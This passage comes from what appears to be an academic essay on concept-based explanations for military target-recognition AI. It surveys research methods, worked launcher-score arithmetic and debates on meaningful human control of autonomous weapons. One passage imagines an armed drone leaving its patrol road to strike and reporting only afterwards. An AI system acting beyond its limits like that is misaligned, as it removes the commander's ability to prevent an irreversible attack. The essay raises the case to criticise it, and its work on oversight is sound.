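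Fel and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a model's output on new images after studying its explanations. In a task about huskies and wolves, where the model had a hidden bias, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were about 1.5 times as accurate as people who saw none, compared with about 1.3 times for the best saliency map. But when the model distinguished two species of fox, no method helped, and the CRAFT group did slightly worse than people without explanations. Telling launchers from drilling rigs may resemble the fox task more than the husky task.

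CRAFT's rectangular crops often cut through objects. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with segments from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose model that outlines objects and their parts. The method, HU-MCD, runs each segment through the classifier while suppressing most of the influence of the surrounding pixels. It then groups segments with similar activations and treats each group as a concept. A concept can have several directions instead of one, so it can cover a row of tubes even if the tubes produce different activations from the side and from above. Everything that fits no concept goes into a remainder.

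This divides an image's activations into parts, a = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_rest. If the last layer only multiplies by weights w and adds, the score divides in the same way, apart from any constant the layer adds:

score = w · a₁ + w · a₂ + … + w · a_rest

The contributions add up to the score the model computed, a property called completeness. Completeness is useful mainly because it lets a tester see the size of the remainder, the part of the score that no named concept accounts for. If the remainder is larger than the contributions of all the named concepts together, the label depends mostly on things nobody has named.

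Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 people images with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts the region belonged to. People chose correctly 70% of the time with HU-MCD, compared with 43% and 31% with two earlier methods and 20% for guessing. They recognised about two-thirds of HU-MCD's concepts. This was the best result of the three methods, but at that rate an officer would not recognise about one concept in three. The test covered ten ImageNet classes, such as zebras and container ships. One of the concepts for a class of frogs was human hands, presumably because people are often photographed holding frogs.

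### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, begin with the score for a single image and work backwards. They build on an older technique that treats the score as a quantity of "relevance" and distributes it over the network. Each neuron j, meaning a unit that outputs one activation, passes its relevance R on to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

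Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and zⱼ is the total that j received. If j received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, the first gets three-quarters of j's relevance. Each neuron adds up the relevance it gets and passes it on. No relevance is lost between layers, so the pixels' relevances add up to the whole score. The resulting saliency map mixes the effects of all concepts.

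Concept relevance propagation separates them with a filter. At a chosen layer, the software keeps the relevance in the channel that represents one concept and sets the rest to zero:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ if j belongs to the concept, otherwise 0

The new map shows only the pixels that raised or lowered the launcher score by way of "launch tubes". The sum over all pixels is the concept's contribution to the score. A sum over part of the image works too:

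contribution of region I = sum of Rᵢ over the pixels i in I

An officer could draw a box around the cylinders and see how much that region contributed to the score. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, an ordinary saliency map marked the bird's head. Concept relevance propagation showed that the model relied most on the dotted plumage on the body and also used a red stripe in the tail.

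A person names a channel by looking at example images in which the channel contributed most to a label. Achtibat and colleagues select the examples by contribution because a channel can be very active without affecting the answer. The maps for the most relevant concepts are ready almost immediately, while a full atlas of an image takes seconds, which matters to an officer who has only four seconds to decide.

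They also asked people to judge from explanations whether a model relied on a black border around its images. With concept relevance propagation, people recognised the reliance in 89% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 73%. With Grad-CAM, a popular saliency map, the figures were 75% and 53%. Yet people rated the concept explanations as the least clear. The most confident participants used a different kind of saliency map, and their answers were hardly better than chance. An army that chose its display by asking operators which one they liked could easily choose one that leads to less accurate judgments.

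The method works best if each channel stands for one concept. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, found that the channel that best matched a concept varied from image to image, so they combine many channels. They also use a vision-language model to name the concepts. Such models, including CLIP, learn from captioned pictures to turn images and text into vectors in a common space, where a photograph of launch tubes should lie close to the words "launch tubes". They attach a small side network to the classifier and train it to turn the classifier's activations into the vector that CLIP gives for the same image. The concept's score Sₜ is the product of the side network's output vector and CLIP's vector for a phrase t.

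The software then calculates how much Sₜ rises with each activation map Aₖ. It uses the results as weights βₖ and adds up the maps:

region of t = β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + …, with negative values set to 0

The method measures a concept's contribution by suppressing the channels that matter most for the concept, one after another, and recording how far the probability of the label falls. A contribution can be negative, as when a classifier mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch, and "yellow" counted heavily against the correct label. When the researchers covered the yellow patches, the classifier labelled the bird correctly.

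CE-FAM produces one region and one contribution for each phrase, which is close to what the officer's screen has to show. The contribution is harder to trust than the region, because channels that respond to launch tubes may also respond to bare soil, and suppressing them would then remove some of the response to both. Kuroki and Yamasaki acknowledge that the true contributions are unknown, so they could judge CE-FAM's only by inspecting examples.

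### Models that compute the label from concepts

The methods above explain models that would give the same label without any explanation. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the concepts inside the model. One part, g, turns the image x into concept scores c. Another part, f, receives only those scores and computes the label:

c = g(x), and label score = f(c)

Engineers can train the two parts separately or together. When they train them together, the software minimises a weighted sum:

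total error = label error + λ × concept error

A larger λ makes the predicted concepts more accurate but may make the label less accurate. Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays, with ten medical concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck models did slightly better than an ordinary network on the X-rays, but the best of them mislabelled 19.9% of the bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

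The officer can correct a model like this. If the cylinders turn out to be pipes, the officer sets "launch tubes" to zero and the model recomputes its label. In the researchers' simulations, such corrections made the labels considerably more accurate. But they stress that a correction changes a value in the model, not the concept in reality. The new label is the one the model would have given if it had detected no tubes, and it may still misidentify the vehicle.

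Somebody has to annotate the concepts in the training images, and shortcuts can make the annotations wrong. Koh and colleagues assigned the birds' attributes by species, so if more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they marked all crows as having black wings. An army that did this for launchers would mark "launch tubes" even on a launcher with its tubes under a tarpaulin. The model might then learn to output "launch tubes" where no tubes are visible.

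Concept scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they name. The scores are usually decimals, so a model trained end to end might score "launch tubes" at 0.83 in a clearing and 0.80 elsewhere, and f could learn to use the difference. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as information leaking through the bottleneck. An early paper from the University of Cambridge, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. The label still depends only on the concept scores, but that guarantees little if the scores carry other information.

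Some newer versions need no human annotation because a language model generates the concepts and CLIP supplies the training scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that these scores are only as reliable as CLIP and may not reflect what is in a particular image.

An ordinary bottleneck model has one score per concept for the whole image, and therefore no regions. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, compute the concepts separately for each patch:

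1. CLIP turns every patch into a vector, and a smoothing step makes the vectors of similar patches more alike.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few directions, describes each patch using a dictionary of 8,192 concepts. On average, it may use only 12 of them per patch.
3. The software names each concept by comparing its direction with CLIP's vectors for a large vocabulary and choosing the closest term. For a narrow concept such as "turtle shell", it first adds the direction of the broader concept "turtle".
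4. For classification, a final layer computes the label from the concept strengths across the image.

The second step amounts to this approximation:

patch vector ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Each patch has its own strength for each concept, so mapping one concept's strength across the patches shows where it appears in the image. On ImageNet, the model labelled 78.9% of images correctly, compared with 80.2% for a classifier using CLIP's ordinary vectors. Paid annotators reviewed about 900 of the concepts, each illustrated by five images with the regions marked, and rated more than half as mostly or completely consistent.

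Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that the naming could be better. The software always chooses the closest term, so every concept gets a name, even if none fits. If the vocabulary contained "launch tube" but not "drill pipe", the software could give the wrong name to a direction for racks of pipe. The officer would then see that name on screen with an accurate outline.

### The launcher's score

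The arithmetic is simplest when the last layer multiplies each concept's activation by a weight and adds a constant, the bias. Suppose the model detects three concepts in the image from the village and has a bias of −1.5:

| Concept | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch tubes | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 0.59 |
| Tracked chassis | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
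| Bare soil | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.65 |

The score is 1.60 + 0.50 + 1.35 − 1.50 = 1.95, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of about 0.88. Without the soil, the score drops to 0.60 and the probability to about 0.65. Without the tubes, they drop to 0.35 and about 0.59.

The soil contributes almost as much as the tubes and far more than the tracks, yet the officer's screen shows only "launch tubes" and "tracked chassis". Perhaps its designer chose to show only vehicle parts to keep the screen tidy. Both concepts on the screen did contribute, but the officer doesn't learn that 39% of the positive contributions came from the soil, which is the best reason to doubt the label.

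The effects of removing concepts add up in the score but not in the probability. Removing the tubes lowers the probability by 29 percentage points, and removing the soil lowers it by 23. Removing both brings the score to −1.0 and the probability to about 0.27, a drop of 61 points rather than the sum of 52. A list of concepts with a percentage next to each can therefore mislead someone who adds them up.

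### Which concepts are enough, and which would change the label

Suppose the model outputs "launcher" whenever the probability is above 0.5, or equivalently, whenever the score is above zero. Removing any one of the three concepts leaves the label unchanged, so testing concepts one at a time would suggest that none of them is necessary. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks at sets of concepts instead.

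An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to preserve the label when the software erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the label. Both have to be minimal, in the sense that the set would no longer do its job if it lost a member. One image can have several minimal sets of different sizes. The launcher image has two of each kind:

- "Launch tubes" is enough to preserve the label, with a score of 0.10.
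- "Tracked chassis" and "bare soil" are enough together, with a score of 0.35.
- Erasing "launch tubes" and "tracked chassis" changes the label, with a score of −0.15.
- Erasing "launch tubes" and "bare soil" changes it too, with a score of −1.00.

The combination of a tracked chassis and bare soil should alarm a tester. An excavator on a building site could produce the same two activations, and the model would label it a launcher without detecting any tubes. The table of contributions contains the same information, but most people would not spot it there.

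In a real network, the software has to erase a concept from the activations. Canizales and colleagues devised a procedure that removes the activations' component along that concept's direction while keeping their components along the other concepts' directions. They also tried two existing procedures, and none of the three was consistently best.

With 300 concepts there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, far too many to check. The researchers reduce the work by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original label. They report evidence for this assumption in their models, and it holds for the launcher image because all three concepts raise the score. Concepts that ought to prevent an attack are the most likely to break it. For example, if the model also had a concept such as "drill mast" with a large negative weight, "launch tubes" might be enough for the original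 label only while the mast stayed erased.

Canizales and colleagues tested classifiers of everyday photographs and satellite images. A single image could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but in most of the groups of images they studied, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image. Many sets mixed sensible concepts with odd ones. One set that helped explain correct labels of ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The word "sausage" could mean that the model responds to long, rounded shapes, or that the direction has the wrong name, and a person can't tell which from the explanation alone. The researchers allowed up to ten hours for each run on a group of images, so testers would need to do this work long before an attack.

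### Scoring the outlines

To check a concept's region, researchers compare it with a mask that a person has drawn around the same part. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

Suppose the model's region for "launch tubes" covers 100 pixels and the person's mask covers 120, with 80 pixels in common. The union is 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 pixels, so the IoU is 80 / 140, or about 0.57. A perfect match would score 1. If the model's region covered 400 pixels and shared only 80 with the mask, the IoU would fall to 80 / 440, or about 0.18, so marking much more of the vehicle than the launch tubes lowers the score.

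A heat map has no sharp edge, so somebody has to decide where the region ends. Wittenmayer and colleagues keep the strongest pixels that together make up 90% of the concept's activation. Kuroki and Yamasaki try many cut-offs, plot the IoU for each and measure the area under the curve. Because even a random region overlaps well with a very large mask, they then rescale the area:

region accuracy = (area − area for a random region) / (area for an ideal region − area for a random region)

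A concept counts as a hit if the result is above 0.5. With a standard classifier and the best of four candidate regions for each concept, CE-FAM hit 44% of objects but only 19% of parts, the category a launch tube would fall into. The two comparison methods hit 11% and 5% of parts.

The score also depends on which images are included. When Wittenmayer and colleagues looked only at images that contained a given part, and took the best-matching concept in each image, CFM's average IoU was 0.44. The average fell to 0.15 when they required the same concept to match the part in every image and counted an IoU of zero wherever only the concept or only the part was present. This stricter measure is closer to the officer's problem, because a drilling rig has no launch tubes, so any region labelled "launch tubes" is wrong even if its outline follows the pipes exactly.

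### Reading the finished explanation

Suppose the screen shows "launch tubes, +1.6" and an outline around the cylinders. If the software works as intended, the officer can conclude that the activations for that area point in the direction its makers named "launch tubes", and that this raised the launcher score by 1.6. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the score really depended on the concept.

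The officer cannot conclude that the vehicle is a working launcher, because a burnt-out launcher or an inflatable decoy might produce the same words and outline. A probability of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88 out of 100 such vehicles are launchers, unless testers have checked the model's probabilities against what vehicles in similar terrain actually were.

The explanation is also limited to the concepts in the model's vocabulary. If the vocabulary has no entry for drill masts, the officer may see a mast next to the cylinders while the explanation shows nothing that counts against the label.

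## The case that concept explanations can meet the requirements

### Describing targets by their parts

The argument for concept explanations starts from the fact that soldiers learn to recognise vehicles by their parts. A US Army training task (Army Study Guide, *Identify Combat Vehicles*) has soldiers compare a vehicle's tracks, turret, main gun and cupola (the commander's small turret on top) with those of known types, then rule out every type that lacks a feature they have observed. To pass, they must name 28 of 40 vehicles correctly. The Australian Army Battle Lab (2026) teaches a similar order, with wheels or tracks first, then hull, armament and turret.

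Rules for weapons can use the same kind of description. In *'Target profiles' as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, Moyes (2019) calls the set of conditions under which a system will apply force a "target profile" and argues that operators rely on these profiles to understand what a system can do. A lawyer could read a profile such as "launch tubes, tracked chassis, no drill mast" and object to it.

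Engineers can give a model this vocabulary too. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) pairs radar images of vehicles with captions. The T-72's caption is "a tracked medium main battle tank", and the D7's is "a tracked medium tractor bulldozer". An officer who saw only "tracked" couldn't tell whether the vehicle was the tank or the bulldozer, so the vocabulary has to include words that distinguish a target from a civilian machine.

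### Finding a reason to doubt the label

People who use an algorithm often have no independent way to check its output. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, propose giving them "defeaters", which can be signs that the system is unreliable in this particular case or independent evidence that its output is wrong. A marked region can help with both. If the outline for "launch tubes" lies on a fallen tree trunk, the officer has a reason to distrust the label, even though the vehicle may still be a launcher. If the outline lies on cylinders that turn out to be drill pipes, the officer has evidence that the label is wrong. With a bare label, the officer could still study the vehicle, but wouldn't know where to look and wouldn't find out that the system had taken a tree trunk for launch tubes.

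Now suppose the officer thinks the vehicle is a rig but isn't certain. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) analyse a similar disagreement between a personnel manager and hiring software. The software leaves out a candidate the manager ranked among the top three. It may have found a pattern the manager missed, or it may be biased. Without knowing the software's reasons, the manager can't tell which, so following either the software or the manager's own ranking would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues concede that a good track record can sometimes settle the matter.

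Baum and colleagues argue that this also undermines responsibility, because people are responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. The manager may know that he is rejecting a candidate, but not that he is discriminating against her. Likewise, the officer may know that the strike targets something the model labelled a launcher, but not that the model based the label partly on bare soil.

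Baum and colleagues distinguish disagreements about the facts from disagreements about what the facts are reasons for. The outline helps with the first kind, because the officer can check whether the cylinders are tubes. The size of each concept's contribution helps with the second, because the officer can agree that there is bare soil in the image and still reject it as a reason to attack. They also want explanations to show when one fact cancels another. A final layer that only adds up contributions does this badly. A drill mast should stop the cylinders from counting at all, but the layer can only subtract something for the mast.

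In a concept bottleneck model, the officer can also set "launch tubes" to zero. If the label stays "launcher", as it does with the numbers from the earlier example, the officer has a good reason to hold fire.

All this requires a list of concepts short enough to read. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a method that builds a bottleneck from concepts a model has already learned and limits each prediction to five of them. Its lead author, Antonio De Santis, expects this to make such models more accountable, but acknowledges that models without a bottleneck are still more accurate.

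### Uses before and after the attack

Testers could find the problem with the soil long before the officer sees the village. Baum and colleagues mention a model that labels an animal a wolf because the picture contains snow. The argument about testing depends least on what an officer can read in four seconds, and it also applies to the patrolling drone.

Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, makes the same point about testing and adds that explanations can be useful even if nobody reads them. Engineers could program a weapon to engage only if its explanation met certain criteria. For example, the drone might fire only if vehicle parts supplied at least three-quarters of the positive contributions to the score. In the village they supplied 61%, so the drone would not have fired.

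After a strike, stored concept scores would give an investigator more information than a label and a time. Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, propose storing a single explanation in three layers, from which operators, decision makers and auditors can each take what they need. The "traceability" layer links the explanation to the model's internal states, the "justification" layer relates features of the input to the output, and the "assurance" layer refers to the policies the system must respect. For the launcher, the traceability layer might hold the activations and outlines, the justification layer the two named concepts, and the assurance layer a note that the software had evaluated a drilling rig as an alternative.

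Their own example is about surveillance rather than strikes. Software flags movement in a marketplace as violent, and audio of rhythmic chanting helps a person with local knowledge recognise a harmless dance. The explanation was useful partly because someone had time to consult a second source.

### A safety argument built on road signs

The most detailed version of the case comes from car safety. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) studies a component that recognises German road signs. When the component detects a roadworks sign, the car hands control back to the driver. The paper aims to strengthen the component's safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context.

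Engineers find this hard with neural networks because they rarely write down exactly what the network should do. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) notes that training data takes the place of a detailed specification. The written requirement may be only to "detect roadworks signs", with the training images supplying the rest. Costa de Araujo and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend and what they have specified.

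The researchers narrow the gap by describing each of 43 signs with concepts for main colour, border colour, shape, numbers and symbols. A roadworks sign is white and triangular, with a red border and a construction symbol. The original requirement covers how many roadworks signs the model finds and how often it is right when it reports one. The researchers add four more tests to these two, one for each of the sign's four concepts.

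The top claim of their argument is that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined context. It rests on five supporting goals, taken from earlier work by Burton and Herd:

| Goal | What concepts add for road signs | Equivalent for the launcher model |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is adequate | A written description of every sign | A list of parts for launchers and for rigs |
| The data are sufficient | No contribution listed for this goal, though concept annotations can reveal gaps | A count of images showing racks of pipe |
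| The design suits the task | A middle layer that people can read | The same |
| Tests demonstrate performance | A pass mark for each concept | A pass mark for "launch tubes" and "drill mast" |
| Faults come to light during use | Rules against impossible combinations | No attack if tubes and mast appear together |

The researchers use "traceability" to mean that an engineer can link a sentence in the specification to a number inside the model, and that number to a test result.

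The readable layer reduced accuracy. Over 50 training runs, the bottleneck model averaged 97.34% accuracy, compared with 99.06% for an ordinary network, so it made nearly three times as many errors. The researchers attribute part of the loss to rounding every concept score to 0 or 1, which they did to stop information from leaking through the decimals.

One trained model got every concept right for 12,288 test images, and it labeled all of those images correctly. Labeling them was easy once the concepts were right, because each sign has its own combination of concepts and the second half of the model only had to learn a lookup table with 43 rows. The other 342 images, where the model got at least one concept wrong, are more informative. It labeled 285 of them incorrectly and 57 correctly. Costa de Araujo and colleagues find cases like these 57 particularly worrying, because a correct label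 with a false reason suggests that the explanation can't be fully trusted.

The rules for use on the road require, for example, exactly one main colour and one shape. They would have flagged a priority sign that the model labelled "no entry" after missing all of the sign's concepts. But they would not have caught the only roadworks sign that the best model missed. The model failed to detect the construction symbol, and the remaining concepts, a white triangle with a red border, make a valid yield sign. Such rules catch only impossible combinations of concepts, so they miss errors that produce a valid sign. A launcher model that detects "launch tubes" on a rack of pipes would make the same kind of error. Still, the engineers could see immediately from the concepts what had gone wrong, which is what a tester or an investigator needs.

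### From road signs to launchers

The argument applies to targeting only if a list of parts can define the target nearly as well as colours and shapes define a sign. Authorities design signs to be recognisable, but armies hide launchers under nets and build decoys. Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect difficulty even with pedestrians, whose features are hard to specify. Vehicles probably fall between signs and pedestrians. Armies already have lists of vehicle parts, but according to the US Army task, grass, dirt and dust often hide the tracks.

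The army would also have to annotate its images one by one. The researchers gave every sign of the same type the same concepts, which does little harm when every yield sign has a red border. Doing the same for launchers would mislabel one whose features are hidden under a tarpaulin.

The most dangerous error also differs between the two systems. A car that misses a roadworks sign may drive into the site, so the four added tests measure how reliably the model finds each concept. For the people at the well, the danger is that the model labels something else as a launcher. Testers would therefore need to know how often "launch tubes" is right when the model reports it, and how reliably the model finds drill masts. The car can also hand over to a driver when the model is uncertain, but the patrolling drone has nobody on board, so its only equivalent is not to fire.

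Finally, the requirements themselves have to be right. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) assigns this to the wider system's safety process, not to the argument about the machine-learning component. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that safety cases for automated driving lacked an argument connecting the whole car's safety to the performance of its perception software, and proposed a template for one. In targeting, that argument would have to derive a pass mark for the concept "launch tubes" from IHL.

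Someone could plausibly set a pass mark for vehicle parts that would help with distinction, at least for some targets. Sari (2026) observes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly in places with few civilians, against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and aircraft. The parts of such an object do much to settle its legal status. But no pass mark for a vehicle part could do much to settle whether an attack is proportionate.

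### A strong claim and a moderate one

The strong claim is that a good concept explanation is enough for meaningful human control, while the moderate claim is that it is one useful, or perhaps necessary, part of such control.

In the United Nations transcripts, the states that defended explainability in Geneva treat it as one condition among several, next to predictability, reliability and traceability, and none claims that it is sufficient alone. Calvert similarly reports a consensus in the weapons debate that control requires transparent and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action and accountability. Costa de Araujo and colleagues claim only to strengthen particular parts of a safety case.

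Baum and colleagues come closest to the strong claim. They conclude that in many disagreements where a person's own reasons are inconclusive, the person can be directly responsible if and only if a suitable explanation is available. But this is a claim about responsibility, and their example is hiring. They are more cautious about meaningful human control, saying that keeping a person in the loop and giving that person reasons "may well be one way" to ensure it. They are also less optimistic about fully autonomous systems, so their argument applies much better to an officer who approves a single strike than to one who sends out an autonomous drone.

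Salmanowitz applies the moderate claim directly to weapons, arguing that explainable AI "will not single-handedly ensure" that autonomous weapons are lawful, but that it could improve testing and supervision and make it easier to assign responsibility.

### How the case fares on the five tests

Concept explanations directly address two of the five tests. They help someone reconstruct an output, because stored scores indicate what the label was based on, but only when used with the rest of the record. They also help people understand the system's limits, as long as testers tell the officers what they learn about pipes and soil.

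Showing that concept explanations meet the other three tests requires further assumptions. An officer can anticipate what the drone will strike only if the test images resembled the road it patrols. Even then, as the ICRC stresses, the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance exactly what it will strike, or when. An officer who knows the model's concepts can foresee only some of its mistakes.

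The officer still needs time and another source of information about the surroundings to make the legal judgement. Responsibility also requires more than an explanation. Salmanowitz would trace a failure to the people who reviewed the system's explanations during testing and then delegated the task to it. That is fair only if the explanations could have revealed the fault and those people had the power to act on it.

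### The factual premises

Even the moderate case depends on four premises that evidence can support or undermine:

1. The explanations are faithful, and the names fit. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) warns that a model's internal representations do not inherently match human concepts. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) adds that different people should attach similar meanings to a concept.
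2. Target recognition models can work well while relying on the parts people would name, rather than on the background. This has to hold for infrared and radar images as well as ordinary video.
3. Operators who see the explanations reject more wrong labels, without rejecting too many right ones, in the time they have.
4. Legal reviewers and investigators can obtain the stored explanations and draw sound conclusions from them. In pathology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes concept explanations as "directly auditable by clinicians", at the cost of preparing the concept labels. But a pathologist can examine the same tissue again, whereas an investigator may have only the stored frame and a crater.

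## The cases that they are unnecessary or insufficient

Some critics think concept explanations would be unnecessary even if all four premises were true, because an army can control a targeting system by testing it, training the people who work with it and limiting where it operates. Others think the explanations would be insufficient, because most of what makes an attack lawful doesn't appear in the image.

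### Predictability without explanation

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) begins with weapons already in service. An anti-radiation missile, for example, attacks whatever emits the radio signature of an enemy radar or jammer. Such weapons usually contain no AI, and nobody expects explanations from them. Their users need to know when they will work and when they won't, and Wood thinks this predictability may be enough for ethical and lawful use. Soldiers can recognise situations that are likely to cause an accident without being engineers.

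Wood extends the argument to opaque AI. Nobody reads the patrolling drone's explanations while it operates, and the officer can't usefully read them in advance either. A list covering everything the drone might encounter, from every angle and in every light, would be too long, and a shorter list would omit things that matter.

If a person can intervene, Wood worries that explanations will mislead them. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog look almost identical. One supposedly shows the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. Concept explanations are less prone to this problem, because they would have to name something flute-like in the picture. But Wood also argues that any explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out subtle factors behind the decision.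 This applies to the launcher's screen, which omitted the bare soil.

Wood also fears that armies will treat explainability as a "check box" and neglect training. Someone who has learned one system may assume that they can operate another because it also gives explanations. He uses Iran Air Flight 655 to show what matters more than explainability. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Wood blames failures of teamwork, including overconfidence in the ship's combat system and a poor interface, rather than opaque software. This is a good argument for training but a weaker one against explanations, since their supporters also want better interfaces.

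*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) offers a theory of knowledge that suits the same position. Reliabilism holds that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say why the process is reliable. Most people trust a thermometer on this basis. Engineers can likewise test an opaque system and come to trust it without knowing how it makes any particular decision. Devitt expects that autonomous weapons will have to be many times more competent than a human soldier in the same conditions, because a software fault may recur in thousands of copies.

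### What a clean test establishes

Suppose testers show the launcher model 300 civilian vehicles, and it labels none of them a launcher. If its true error rate is p, and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A model that is wrong 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a model that is wrong more often would be less likely to pass. Passing the test therefore bounds the error rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free trials, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them. A single error in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

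This only works if the trials are independent, and 300 frames of the same truck are closer to one trial than to 300.

Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how the army uses the model. If the rate really is 1%, and the drone passes 200 civilian vehicles in a morning, the chance that it labels at least one a launcher is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If it passes only 20, the chance is about 18%. The officer can greatly reduce the danger by choosing a quieter road or a shorter patrol, however opaque the model is.

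### Handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares opaque AI systems to combat assault dogs. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with the dog can often sense when it is about to misbehave. Wood wants soldiers to think of themselves as handlers of AI systems rather than users. They should take part in training the system and try to trick or break it. In the field, they decide when to "take off the leash" and are responsible for what happens next. After a mission, they should help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

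Wood's dog, Buddy, appears in both papers. In the earlier one, Wood lists six ways Buddy sniffs. One of them means that Buddy knows there is food nearby, and he has to go on the leash immediately because some human food can kill a dog. Wood could tell a stranger that this kind of sniffing is faster and more frantic, but an explanation like this is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the dog normally behaves.

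The same is true of "launch tubes, +1.6". An officer who had watched the model label thousands of vehicles would know whether 1.6 was typical for a real launcher or suspiciously low. That officer would also nearly pass the test on responsibility, because one person would both understand the system and expect to answer for it.

The comparison with dogs has limits, several of which Wood points out himself. A network can spread one mistake across many drones. Software fails because of things like programming errors or bad training data, while a dog might fail out of fear. Soldiers may also become too attached to a machine that the army bought to be lost in place of a person. Wood mentions a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot.

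A dog's handler can watch its ears, tail and pace, but the launcher model's handler sees only what the software displays. If that is just a label and a probability, the handler has little to become familiar with. Displaying concepts could give the handler more to learn, like Buddy's six kinds of sniffing. Wood accepts that explanations may help a handler who already knows the system well, although they could also create a false sense of security and dull their intuition. He thinks only research on real teams can settle this.

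### Command instead of control

Two other proposals would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, adapts medicine's advance care directive, in which patients set out which treatments they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander could write an "advance control directive" for a system that will act too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow. Before writing it, the commander would have to work with the system in exercises and in simulations that run at a human pace, slowing down a cyber defence system or speeding up a submarine's long patrol.

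Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that medical care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life rarely follow a plan. Decisions in war are hardly more likely to follow one, although a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind about the agreement. Devitt also compares the commander's approval to informed consent. Commanders who lack relevant facts are not deciding freely and can't be fully responsible for the decision. This applies to an officer who signs a directive for the launcher drone without hearing about the bare soil, so the proposal still depends on somebody finding out about the soil.

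*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) builds on mission command, a doctrine under which commanders say what they want to achieve and why, and subordinates work out how. In its fictional example, a driverless vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander has ordered it to ask for guidance if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the change while it is under way.

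This is sensible for an ambulance, but an armed drone that behaved similarly might leave its ten kilometres of road to pursue a launcher and report the strike afterwards. Because later approval could not undo the strike, a commander would need some limits that the machine may never reinterpret, however well it seems to understand the mission's purpose.

Hepworth and colleagues also see a role for explanations. They object to constant supervision of the vehicle, which the army in their story trained, evaluated and certified for such missions months before, but they want its outputs to be transparent and explainable to the commander.

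### Which conditions are alike

The 1% bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, and it is hard to know which conditions those are. Suppose only six of the 300 civilian vehicles were drilling rigs. Classifying all six correctly would bound the error rate for rigs at only about 39%, because a model that misclassified 39% of rigs would still get six in a row right about 5% of the time.

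Testing the model on more rigs might not help. Suppose all the launchers in the test images stood on bare soil and all the rigs on grass. A model that classified them by the ground alone would make no errors, even in 3,000 trials of the same kind, but it would then label every rig on bare soil a launcher.

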